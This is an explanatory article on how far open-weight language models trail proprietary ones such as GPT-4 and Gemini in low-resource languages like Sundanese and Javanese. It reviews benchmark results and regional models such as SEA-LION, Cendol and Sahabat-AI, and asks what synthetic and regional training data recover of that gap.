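# The gap between open models and GPT-4 in low-resource languages, and whether synthetic data can close it

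## What are low-resource languages, open models and synthetic data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn languages from text. There is an enormous amount of text in English and almost none in most of the world's languages. A model that writes good English may therefore write poor Sundanese, a language of western Java, and the shortfall tends to be larger in models that anyone can download than in the best commercial ones. A common remedy is to train a weaker model on synthetic data, which is text, questions or answers that a strong model has written in the neglected language. People disagree about whether this brings the weaker model closer to the stronger one, partly because they mean different things by "low-resource", "open" and "the gap".

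### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language, however many people speak it, has little digital text and few labelled datasets, which are collections of examples with the right answers attached, such as sentences marked as positive or negative. Researchers use the term loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found the term applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers closely and found four criteria for the term: a community's political and economic position, the people and devices available to it, the existing data and tools, and how much say speakers have in the technology. Lack of data was the most common criterion and bears most directly on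 training a model.

A language with many speakers can still have little data. Sundanese has 34 million speakers according to *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022), or 32 million according to *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025). In November 2021, the Sundanese Wikipedia held less than 25 MB of articles, while languages with similar numbers of speakers had more than 1.5 GB, at least sixty times as much. Javanese, the largest regional language of Indonesia, had under 50 MB, while Italian had more than 3 GB.

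Indonesia has more than 700 languages, but most writing is in the national language, Indonesian. It grew out of Malay, which traders across the archipelago already shared. A youth congress proclaimed it the unifying language in 1928, and since independence it has been the main language of schools, mass media and government. News sites, usually a good source of clean text, mostly publish in Indonesian, even when their readers speak another language at home. Most of the smaller languages are mainly spoken, and Aji and colleagues point out that most local languages have no agreed written standard, so what text exists is inconsistent.

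Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese have registers, levels of politeness with their own vocabulary, which divide the supply of text further. "Me" is *kula* in Krama, the formal register of Javanese, and *aku* in Ngoko, the casual one; "want" is *badé* in formal Sundanese and *arék* among friends. Aji and Cohn had professional translators translate the same Indonesian material into both Javanese registers. Each version used between 3,600 and 3,800 distinct words, and the two had only 2,130 in common. A model trained mostly on casual Javanese, the kind common on social media, has therefore been trained on rather little of the language a person would use with an employer or a grandparent.

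Indonesian, which has about 198 million speakers, ranks 11th among the 8,168 languages that Massoud and Ahmadi score from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Nearly three quarters of the languages score below 10. The index measures only presence, so a language gets credit for being on a model's list of supported languages even if the model handles it badly. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in twelve Southeast Asian languages, also classes Indonesian as high-resource, and puts Javanese and Sundanese in the low tier. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) rates Indonesian as medium, and notes that it makes up 0.95% of Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, compared with 6% for German. Whether Indonesian is classed as high or medium, a good result in it is weak evidence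 of how well a model handles Sundanese.

### Open-weight, proprietary and regional models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are used to calculate the probabilities of what comes next in a text. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are open-weight models, or open models for short, which means anyone can download their weights, run the models on their own machines and train them further. "Open" refers only to the weights. The developer may keep the training data secret, and the licence may restrict use. For example, the licence for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, forbids commercial use.

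The owner of a proprietary model keeps its weights private. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude send text to the company's service and receive text back. A university group in Bandung with a collection of Sundanese books can train Gemma on them, but it can train a proprietary model on them only as far as the owner permits.

Regional models are open-weight models that a team has trained or adapted for one country or region. SEA-LION and Sailor2 are for Southeast Asia, and Cendol and Sahabat-AI are for Indonesia. Regional models are often built on another developer's general model. Sahabat-AI and the third version of SEA-LION are both built on Gemma, so comparing either with Gemma gives a fairly clean measure of what the regional training added. The two did not improve equally on Aji and Cohn's tests, which Aji and Cohn attribute to how each team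 designed that training.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of raw text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but is a poor assistant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, notes that even the base version of GPT-4 "does not readily follow instructions". If asked for a recipe in Sundanese, a base model might well continue with more requests for recipes.

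Continued pretraining trains an existing model further in the same way, but on raw text in the target language. This text is ordinary prose, such as articles, stories or transcripts, without labelled questions and answers. The aim is to help the model learn the language's words and grammar better.

Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised finetuning, instead uses pairs of requests and good responses. The model still predicts tokens, but usually only its predictions of the response are used to adjust it. The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) show the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The base version could not handle the test questions until the researchers put worked examples before them. The instruction-tuned version, for which Meta reports more than 10 million training examples, could handle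 the questions without worked examples.

A language like Sundanese is short of both kinds of material, running text and request–response pairs, and a strong model can write either.

### Three ways for a teacher to make data

The model that generates the training data is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. The teacher is usually larger and may be proprietary or open. Miranda and colleagues surveyed existing multilingual datasets and found that most were made using one or more of three methods.

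One method is to translate English items. This is easy because English has so many, but translation keeps their content, and a question about snow is a poor test of common sense in a country without winter. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, therefore had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, adapt English questions to Indonesian life before a translation program put them into Sundanese. In the adapted set, "snow" became *hujan abu vulkanik* (volcanic ashfall) and "beaver" became "komodo". Miranda and colleagues had the teacher translate only the request and then write a new response in the target language.

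Another method is to generate new items directly in the target language, starting from a topic or a few sample items. Putri and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a category, such as food, and a concept within it, and asked for a multiple-choice question in Sundanese with the correct answer. Given the name of a dish, the teacher model might write a question about the occasion on which people serve it. The teacher has to supply the grammar, the idiom and the knowledge of what Sundanese people eat and when itself.

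The teacher can also respond to prompts that already exist. Miranda and colleagues collected nearly 8,000 Indonesian examples from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. If somebody had asked, in Indonesian, how to wash batik without fading it, the teacher would write a new answer, and the question and answer would become one training pair. These questions reflect what people want to know, but finding enough of them gets harder as the language gets rarer.

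Real projects mix these methods. According to Miranda and colleagues, most of the SEA-LION training data began as English examples from one open model, Qwen, and a second, Gemma, translated them into the regional languages. In work on English, the teacher also rewrites existing pairs to make them harder or more detailed, which Kim and colleagues treat as a separate method.

### Two gaps, and the share recovered

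"The gap between open models and GPT-4" can mean the gap with GPT-4 as it stood in 2023, a fixed standard that an open model can match and surpass, or the gap with whichever proprietary model leads now, a standard that changes over time. In Han and colleagues' 2026 tests, models such as Gemini-3.7-Flash, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 take the place GPT-4 once held.

Some invented numbers show how the two can disagree. Suppose that in 2023 GPT-4 scored 60 on a test in Sundanese and the best open model 40. Three years later an open model scores 70 and the leading proprietary model 90. The open model has beaten GPT-4 by ten points, and it is still twenty points behind the leader, exactly as far as in 2023. "Open models have caught up" and "open models have not caught up" are both true. Nigatu and colleagues had something similar in mind when they compared low-resource languages to Achilles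 chasing the tortoise, after "a goalpost that is always moving", though the race they described was between languages and not between models. (The drop in a single model's score from English to Sundanese is a separate quantity again, and a model can shrink it while remaining far behind the leader in both.)

For judging a training method, the useful figure is how much of a gap it closed. The share of the gap recovered is the student's gain divided by the distance it had to cover:

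$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before}}{\text{reference} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student model's score rises from 40 to 50 and the reference model scores 80, the student has recovered 10 points of the original 40-point gap, or 25%. A negative share means training lowered the student's score, and a share above 100% means the student outscored the reference.

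The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the reference score. The same rise from 40 to 50 recovers half the gap if the reference is 60, all of it if the reference is 50, and about 18% if it is 95. It also depends on when the reference was measured. If the leading model improved from 80 to 90 while the student was training, the student has recovered a quarter of the original gap but is still 40 points behind.

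Published figures need to be read with this in mind, because researchers often choose a modest reference. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced the measure as "performance gap recovered" to assess how well a strong model does after learning from a weaker model's labels. The starting point was the weak model's score, and the reference was the same strong model's score after training on correct answers. Kim and colleagues adapted the measure to synthetic data, with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and Meta's own instruction-tuned version as the reference. A share of 50% in their results therefore means half the improvement that Meta's tuning achieved on a small model, and does not measure the distance to GPT-4.

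Miranda and colleagues made the same kind of choice, measuring the gap between OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, and its instruction-tuned version. Students trained on Indonesian data from the proprietary GPT-4o mini recovered about 200% of that gap on average over three tests, and students trained on its Arabic data recovered about minus 200%. The Indonesian students overtook the small tuned model, not their teacher. Such extreme values can also easily occur when the reference is only slightly better than the untrained student, because the student's gain is divided by that small difference. If the reference scores one point higher than the untrained student, a gain of two points counts as 200%.

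Every score in the formula also comes from a test, whose questions and answers can be written by native speakers (a human-written test) or by a model (a model-written test). Putri and colleagues made both kinds for Sundanese, with about 1,500 questions from native speakers and about 1,200 that GPT-4 Turbo wrote directly in the language. The student's and the reference model's scores may change by different amounts from one test to the other, and if they do, the share recovered changes too.

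## How far did open models trail GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024?

On Indonesian school exams, GPT-4 scored about 22 points higher on a 100-point scale than the best open model tested. On questions about regional customs, written in Indonesian, its lead was under three points. There is less evidence for the regional languages themselves, because most of the studies that covered them compared open models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, or with no proprietary model at all. Newer models have since superseded every model in these studies, so the scores show only how large the gap was initially.

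### School exams

*Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah et al., 2023) introduced IndoMMLU, a test of 14,981 multiple-choice questions that seven Indonesian teachers collected from exams, from the first grade to university entrance. About a quarter of the questions concern nine local languages and cultures, including Sundanese, Javanese and Madurese. Random guessing scores about 24% overall, and a pupil typically needs 65% to 70% to pass.

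GPT-3.5 scored highest of the 24 models, at 53.2%. The best open model, mT0-xxl, scored 42.5%. With 13 billion parameters, it beat the much larger LLaMA 65B (35.8%) and Falcon 40B (32.1%). Koto, Aisyah and colleagues suspect that the two larger models were pretrained without any Indonesian text. If so, the choice of training text mattered more than size.

The gap disappeared on questions about local languages and cultures, where GPT-3.5 scored 39.3% and mT0-xxl 39.6%. Both were failing scores, and guessing would give 26.6%. mT0-xxl was about ten points better in Javanese and Sundanese, while GPT-3.5 was better in Banjarese, Dayak Ngaju and Minangkabau culture. In Sundanese, GPT-3.5 fell from 50% on primary-school questions to 38% on those for senior high school. Language was only part of the problem. Schools in West Sumatra teach Minangkabau culture in Indonesian, yet GPT-3.5 correctly answered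 only 38% of the primary-school questions on it, compared with 75% of those on Indonesian language at the same level.

GPT-4 is missing from these results because Koto, Aisyah and colleagues did not yet have access to it. *Komodo* (Owen, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) later reported a score of 69.8%, a pass, for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Its scores for GPT-3.5, between 51% and 53%, are close to the original one, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. The best open model tested was Cohere's Aya-101, which scored 47.7%, less than six points behind GPT-3.5 and 22 points behind GPT-4. However, the GPT-4 score is an average across subjects that include chemistry in Indonesian and Sundanese songs, so it is not a measure of how good GPT-4 was at Sundanese.

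### Regional customs, tested in Indonesian

The best result for an open model in this period comes from *IndoCulture*, by Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024). They recruited two long-term residents from each of eleven provinces to write questions about topics such as local food, weddings, family, death and farming. Each of the 2,429 questions gives one sentence and three possible continuations, only one of which fits the province. One question, for example, is about the traditional wedding dress of Aceh. They kept a question only if a second resident of the same province answered it correctly, so human accuracy is 100% by construction. Random guessing scores 33%.

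Koto, Mahendra and colleagues tested 27 models and got the best results when the prompt named the province. With that prompt, GPT-4 scored 75.9% and the open Llama-3 70B scored 73.3%, well ahead of GPT-3.5 at 62.7%. Their abstract describes the other open models as below 50%, which slightly understates the results. Llama-3 8B reached 59%, and mT0-xxl and two regional models, Merak and SeaLLM, reached 52% or 53%. Most of the rest scored below 50%.

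Llama-3's near tie with GPT-4 is a real but narrow achievement. The questions cover eleven regional cultures but are all in Indonesian, so a model could do well without being able to read Balinese. The GPT-4 version dated from June 2023 and Llama-3 came out in 2024, so the open model nearly matched a version of GPT-4 that was about a year old.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's ability. Koto, Mahendra and colleagues asked three models to write out and explain their answers to 200 of the questions, then checked the results by hand. Llama-3 and GPT-4 still got about 70% right, but the explanation was wrong for 29% of Llama-3's correct answers and 34% of GPT-4's. Merak, the best of the Indonesian models, dropped from 53% on multiple choice to 29.5% on written answers, and only 4.5% of its responses combined a correct answer with a sound explanation. This small regional model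 therefore trailed GPT-4 by much more on written answers than on multiple choice.

### Cendol and Komodo, two models trained for Indonesia

Two teams tried to do better by training open models specifically on Indonesian languages. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (*Cendol*, 2024) collected 53.5 million prompts and used them to tune versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and Google's mT5 with 300 million to 13 billion parameters. About 41 million of the prompts came from existing labelled datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and translation, which the team recast as instructions. Most of the others came from Wikipedia and similar sources, in Indonesian and 18 local languages.

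The best Cendol model scored 20% higher on language-understanding tasks than open models of comparable size, such as BLOOMZ, SeaLLM and Merak. The score was weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The comparison did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it does not measure the gap between Cendol and GPT-4.

Much of that lead also depended on testing Cendol on tasks it had trained on. Its scores were 20 to 30 points lower on tasks outside its training data. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tuned a smaller model directly on both groups of tasks, and from this they estimated that the new tasks were about 10 points harder. They attributed the remaining 10 to 20 points to Cendol's failure to generalise.

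Human ratings showed the same weakness. Three annotators rated responses to 60 task prompts, such as requests for a summary or translation, and to 100 general prompts that required local knowledge. The task-tuned version of Cendol got far more top ratings than its rivals on the task prompts but failed almost completely on the general ones. Further tuning for conversation improved the responses to general prompts, but only a few reached a human standard, and the models' scores on the original tasks fell by up to 10 points.

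Cendol set the best scores on a test of figurative language in Javanese and Sundanese, at 55.8% and 55.5%, but guessing would score 50% because the test offers two possible meanings for each phrase. On IndoMMLU, its models scored between 13% and 24%, no better than guessing, while Merak scored 46% in the same comparison.

Komodo-7B challenged OpenAI more directly. Owen and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, added about 3,000 Indonesian and regional words to its vocabulary, and continued its pretraining on 8.8 billion tokens of textbooks, subtitles, news and other text. They covered eleven regional languages: Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Javanese, Lampungnese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Sundanese and Toba Batak. They then tuned the model on labelled tasks and some responses from ChatGPT, so its training depended partly on a proprietary model.

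In the abstract, Owen and colleagues name GPT-3.5 among the models that Komodo outperformed, but in their full results GPT-4 beat Komodo, averaging 74.7 over nine tests to Komodo's 71.1. Two of those tests make GPT-4's lead look too small. On one reading test, GPT-4 scored 72 to Komodo's 90 because it refused to answer most of the time. Another test, on whether an Indonesian and an English sentence agree, came from the same textbooks as Komodo's training data, though from a held-out part. Without those two tests, GPT-4's lead grows to nine points. On IndoMMLU alone, it was nearly 27 points.

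Komodo clearly beat GPT-4 on one test, which involves labelling short texts as positive, negative or neutral in Indonesian and ten regional languages. Komodo got 79.3% right, Aya-101 74.6% and GPT-4 66.1%. Komodo was the best model in Acehnese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Madurese and Toba Batak, and came second in Sundanese, Balinese, Banjarese and Minangkabau. Evidently, other models could beat GPT-4 in small languages in 2023, at least on a simple task.

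Owen and colleagues also tested how much Komodo's extra pretraining helped. They gave Llama-2-7B the same instruction tuning without that pretraining, and it averaged 68.9, against 72.6 for Komodo in that comparison. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B had averaged only 32.9 in the main results. The 68.9 and 32.9 averages may not cover exactly the same tests, but the difference is so large that most of the improvement must have come from the tuning data.

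### Summaries in Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese

Training on examples of the task could matter more than using a larger or proprietary model. For *NusaDialogue*, Purwarianti, Adhista and colleagues (2025) had 73 native speakers write more than 10,000 dialogues with one-paragraph summaries in each of Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese. They trained three small models on about 8,200 of these pairs per language, and only prompted much larger models to do the same task.

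They scored the summaries from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one in the same order.

| Model | Minangkabau | Balinese | Buginese |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBART, trained on the task | 45.3 | 34.4 | 41.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with two examples in the prompt | 14.5 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Llama-2 13B, with two examples in the prompt | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

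IndoBART is an open Indonesian model with about 132 million parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of Llama-2 13B. Prompted open models did very poorly in these languages, but IndoBART far outperformed GPT-3.5 after training on a few thousand examples. Purwarianti and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so it is unknown whether IndoBART would have beaten it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the prompted models because the prompts asked for a one-paragraph summary without specifying the language. A model that summarised a Balinese conversation in good Indonesian would have scored badly. Adding two examples to the prompt, which would have made the expected language clear, raised GPT-3.5's Balinese score from 12 to 21.5, but the other two languages gained only two to four points. The published results also show every trained model scoring zero for two-word sequences shared with the human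 summary, which is hard to reconcile with a ROUGE-L of 45. I would trust the ranking more than the exact numbers.

Purwarianti and colleagues also trained IndoBART on two of the languages and tested it on the third. It still scored between 37 and 42, far above any prompted model. So much of what it learned was probably how to do the task, such as how long a summary should be and which details to keep, and this carried over to the language missing from its task examples.

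### Traditional scripts

All the tests discussed so far use the Latin alphabet. Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Buginese and several other languages also have traditional scripts, which survive in manuscripts, on street signs and in school lessons. For *NUSAAKSARA*, Adilazuarda, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) scanned 75 books in eight such scripts and had experts type out samples, convert them to Latin letters and translate them into Indonesian.

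Nearly every model, proprietary or open, failed when the input was an image. The character error rate is the number of corrections needed divided by the length of the correct text. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, and the open Llama 3.2 both averaged above 1, meaning they made more errors than there were characters to read. Both often invented long passages of text. GPT-4o partly managed Jawi, an Arabic-based script for Malay, with an error rate of 0.44.

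GPT-4o outperformed the open models once the models received the scripts as typed characters. When converting the scripts to Latin letters, GPT-4o had an average error rate of 0.3, while Llama 3.2 had 1.0 and the other open models in the main comparison did worse. For the Sundanese script, the rates were 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Llama. GPT-4o also translated the typed scripts into Indonesian better, scoring 22.9 to Llama's 11.3 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Both scores are poor, but GPT-4o could partly read scripts that the open models could barely read.

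Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested translation from the same texts in Latin letters, and included Cendol, whose original evaluation had no comparison with a GPT-4-class model. From Sundanese into Indonesian, GPT-4o scored 48.0, Cendol 34.5, and Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model without Cendol's local training, 25.5. Local training helped, but Cendol still scored well below GPT-4o. In Buginese, which has much less text, all three were weak, at 22.8, 16.8 and 16.2 respectively.

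### African languages and Latvian

Open models trailed in African languages as well as in those of Indonesia. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) hired professional translators to translate English tests of logic, mathematics and general knowledge into African languages. Averaged over 16 of these languages, GPT-4o scored 59.0 and the best open model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 37.1. This 22-point gap was about twice the gap in English, where GPT-4o scored 86.9 and Gemma 2 27B scored 76.3.

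The averages hide how much the gap varied between languages. These are the percentages of primary-school mathematics problems that each model solved:

| Language | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.6 | 84.0 | −1.6 |
| Swahili | 73.6 | 78.8 | 5.2 |
| Hausa | 49.6 | 64.8 | 15.2 |
| Yoruba | 22.4 | 62.0 | 39.6 |
| Oromo | 12.8 | 61.2 | 48.4 |
| Ewe | 7.6 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

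A small gap between an open model and GPT-4 is good news only if the scores themselves are high. GPT-4o and Gemma were close in English and Swahili because both did well, and close in Ewe because neither could do the problems. The gap was very large in Yoruba and Oromo, which GPT-4o could handle and Gemma mostly could not. The tie on Indonesia's local languages in IndoMMLU was more like the Ewe result than the English one.

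Gemma could evidently do the mathematics, since it solved the same problems in English. When Adelani and colleagues machine-translated all the test questions into English, Gemma's average over the three tests rose from 37.1 to 48.0, closing half of the gap to GPT-4o's score on the original questions without any further training. GPT-4o's own average fell to 49.6 on the translated questions, presumably because it handled the original languages better than the translation program did.

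As with the Indonesian summaries, training on task data made up for the model's smaller size. AfroXLMR-76L, an open model with only 559 million parameters, had already been trained on text in the African languages concerned. Adelani and colleagues trained it further on 400,000 English examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It then scored 65.7% in the African languages, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 64.3% and far ahead of Gemma at 42.8%.

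A smaller study by Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), *LAG-MMLU*, included a much larger open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On 112 general-knowledge questions in English, it scored 83.9%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 82.1%. It scored 68.8% against GPT-4o's 75.9% in Latvian, and 41.1% against 46.4% in Giriama, a language of about 700,000 people in Kenya. The difference in Giriama is only six answers and could easily be chance. Still, Llama trailed in both languages after matching GPT-4o in English, which is consistent with the African results.

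By then o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, had overtaken GPT-4o. It scored 64.3% in Giriama, 18 points more than GPT-4o. On *Uhura* (2024), a set of science questions in African languages, o1-preview averaged 92.4%, GPT-4o 77.0% and the best open model, again Gemma 2 27B, 42.6%. The open model trailed GPT-4o by 34 points and o1-preview by 50.

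## How large is the gap in 2026?

On mathematics and science questions in eight low-resource Southeast Asian languages, the leading proprietary model scores 13 to 15 points higher than the best general open model tested, on a 100-point scale. In English its lead is at most half as large. On questions about Indonesian customs, a much bigger open model trails by about five points. These figures compare open models with newer proprietary models, not with GPT-4. Open models have probably passed the GPT-4 of 2023 on harder tests too, but few researchers have tested both on the same questions.

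### DeepSEA

The most direct measurement is DeepSEA, which Han and colleagues at Google Research published in October 2026. They took five existing tests and hired professional translators to add the missing languages, so models can be tested on largely the same material in English and in twelve Southeast Asian languages. Four count as high-resource (Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino) and eight as low-resource (Javanese, Sundanese, Malay, Cebuano, Ilocano, Burmese, Khmer and Lao).

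Each language has 250 school mathematics problems, 735 biology, chemistry and physics questions from IndoMMLU, and 1,190 reading questions answered by copying text from a passage. The other two tasks are writing a one-sentence summary of an English article and translating from English. Native speakers checked a sample of the new translations for three of the tasks and judged 91% to 96% of them accurate.

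These are the results for Google's proprietary Gemini-3.7-Flash, which did best overall, and its open Gemma-3-27B:

| Task | Gemini, English | Gemma, English | Gemini, low-resource | Gemma, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 99.2 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 83.6 |
| Science (% correct) | 86.5 | 79.2 | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Reading (word overlap) | 87.9 | 85.5 | 81.7 | 73.9 |
| Summaries (character overlap) | 37.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 29.7 |
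| Translation (errors, lower is better) | – | – | 3.5 | 6.1 |

Gemini scored almost as well in the low-resource languages as in English on everything but reading. Gemma scored 12 points lower in mathematics and 8 points lower in science than it did in English. In mathematics, Gemma trailed Gemini by 3.2 points in English and by 12.8 points in the low-resource languages, so about three quarters of the larger gap appeared only when the language changed. In science, half of the gap did.

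Smaller open models did far worse. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93.2% of the mathematics problems in English and 36.2% in the low-resource languages, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.6% to 38.8%. Qwen was six points behind Gemini in English but 60 points behind in the low-resource languages, so English mathematics scores are a poor basis for choosing a model for those languages.

The group averages also hide differences between languages. Gemma-3-27B solved only 68.8% of the problems in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, and did worst at reading and summarising in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which have their own scripts. Gemini-3-Flash, a slightly older proprietary model, scored above 92% in mathematics in all twelve languages. Since the low-resource group includes Malay, a close relative of Indonesian, the group's average is only a rough guide to performance in Sundanese.

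Google made the benchmark, the winning proprietary model (Gemini) and the best general open model (Gemma), but the gap also appears with other companies' proprietary models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 beat Gemma by 9 to 12 points in low-resource mathematics and science. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 65.8 in reading, below Gemma. Han and colleagues found that it often paraphrased answers it had been told to copy, so that score is a poor measure of how well it understood the passages.

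Some of Gemini 3.7's lead over Gemma 3 may reflect its later release, in 2026 rather than 2025. Han and colleagues also tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is from 2025 as well. It led Gemma 3 in the low-resource languages by 10.4 points in mathematics and 12.0 in science, so the extra year explains only two or three points of the gap in either subject. In reading, however, Gemini-2.5-Pro led by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.8 for Gemini 3.7.

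Model size is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The largest open models in DeepSEA have 27 billion parameters, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released open models many times larger. DeepSEA therefore shows how far medium-sized open models trail, and the gap may well be smaller for the best open model.

### What regional training added

The regional model SEA-LION v4 can be used to estimate how much of the gap extra training on Southeast Asian text can close. AI Singapore built it by continuing the pretraining of Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The team tested methods on versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters, then applied the successful ones to the 27-billion-parameter model. The main difficulty was teaching the model about new languages and cultures without damaging its existing abilities, so the team mixed new text with data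 from the original training. It also merged a specialised model with its base to combine the strengths of both.

The table gives the share of the gap recovered in DeepSEA's low-resource languages, with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the reference. The first two columns each compare a SEA-LION model with the Gemma model of the same size and generation. The last compares two generations of Gemma, neither with regional training.

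| Task | SEA-LION v4 27B over Gemma 3 27B | SEA-LION v3 9B over Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B over Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2% | 25% | 49% |
| Science | 0% | 12% | 50% |
| Reading | 6% | 33% | 38% |
| Summaries | −14% | 40% | 24% |
| Translation | 4% | 28% | 55% |

SEA-LION v4 closed almost none of the gap. It scored 83.8 in low-resource mathematics, compared with 83.6 for Gemma 3, a difference of about four problems in 2,000. Its summaries were slightly worse than Gemma's. Han and colleagues correctly describe the model's performance as impressively competitive with general models of similar size, but Gemma 3 already performed nearly as well.

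The previous version, SEA-LION v3, achieved much more. With 9 billion parameters, it raised Gemma 2's score in low-resource mathematics from 61.2 to 70.0 and recovered between an eighth and two fifths of the gap across the five tasks. It performed roughly as well as the general Gemma 2 model three times its size. But Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, then closed about half of its predecessor's gap in mathematics, science and translation.

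One explanation is that Google's own training had by then taught Gemma much of what regional training used to add, leaving less for AI Singapore to improve. The calculation cannot establish this, because the two SEA-LION versions differ in size and training as well as in their starting points. Mixing old text with new to limit damage may also have limited the gains. Averaging over eight languages would dilute any improvement confined to the few that AI Singapore concentrated on.

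Regional training can also help with one task and not another. Sailor-2-20B, a different Southeast Asian model, scored 77.6% on mathematics in low-resource languages, more than twice Qwen2.5-7B's score. In science it scored 34.3%, well below Qwen's 49.2%.

### Why LoraxBench found a smaller lead

A year earlier, Aji and Cohn drew a milder conclusion from LoraxBench, their tests in Indonesian and 19 local languages. They wrote that commercial models such as Gemini did well but that the gap with open models was "not as significant", and they saw no clear lead for regional models over general ones. Their detailed scores show larger differences than that summary suggests.

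LoraxBench has six tasks, all based on Indonesian material that native speakers translated and other native speakers checked. In causal reasoning, a model picks the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. In language inference, it classifies one statement as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Cultural questions have three options. The remaining tasks are reading comprehension, answering the same questions without the passage, and translation into Indonesian.

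These scores are for casual Sundanese. The appendix labels the columns for all three languages with registers as Javanese, but the text gives the order of the languages. Sahabat-AI is a further-trained version of SEA-LION v3.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Sahabat-AI 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 65.5 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Language inference | 65.3 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 82.1 |
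| Cultural questions | 61.6 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 66.3 | 81.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 72.8 | 63.6 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 68.7 |
| Questions without the passage | 9.4 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Translation into Indonesian | 72.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Gemini leads the best open model by 8 to 12 points on the three multiple-choice tasks, about as much as in DeepSEA. It trails the open model on the two kinds of factual question. Across all six tasks, Gemini appears to have a modest lead because these opposite results partly offset each other.

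The factual questions are weak evidence that open models have caught up. Aji and Cohn suspect that a model can often answer a "who" question by copying a name from the passage without fully understanding the question. When models answer without the passage, an answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact reference wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15.8% on this measure and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26.5%, so scores may partly depend on a model's style of answering. But Aji and Cohn saw a similar trend when they rescored the answers with a model as judge, which suggests that strict matching doesn't fully explain the results.

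Many of the open models were also too weak for a comparison between regional and general ones to reveal much about regional training. In Sundanese causal reasoning, where guessing gives 50%, 11 of the 17 open models scored below 60%.

The scoring also favoured open models. Aji and Cohn tried several prompts and reported each model's best result. For open models, they could also compare the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which Gemini's service did not allow. The extra method gave open models more chances of a lucky score, especially in causal reasoning, which has only 365 questions per language. It also meant that an open model could get credit for understanding a question even if it wrote its answer in the wrong format.

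The two benchmarks also differ in how much writing in the local language they require. LoraxBench mostly tests whether a model can read a local language, and its translations go into Indonesian, which these models write well. DeepSEA's translations go from English into the local language. Reading Sundanese is easier for a model that knows Indonesian, since the two share some grammar and vocabulary. Even so, the gap in reading can be wide in languages with less text. When translating into Indonesian, Gemini led the best open model by 3 points from casual Sundanese and by more than 12 from casual Madurese.

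Sahabat-AI has a clear lead, although regional models as a group do not. GoTo and AI Singapore built it by continuing to pretrain SEA-LION v3 on about 50 billion tokens, according to GoTo's model card, *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 base*. NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* lists the instruction-tuning data as around 448,000 Indonesian, 96,000 Javanese and 98,000 Sundanese pairs of requests and responses.

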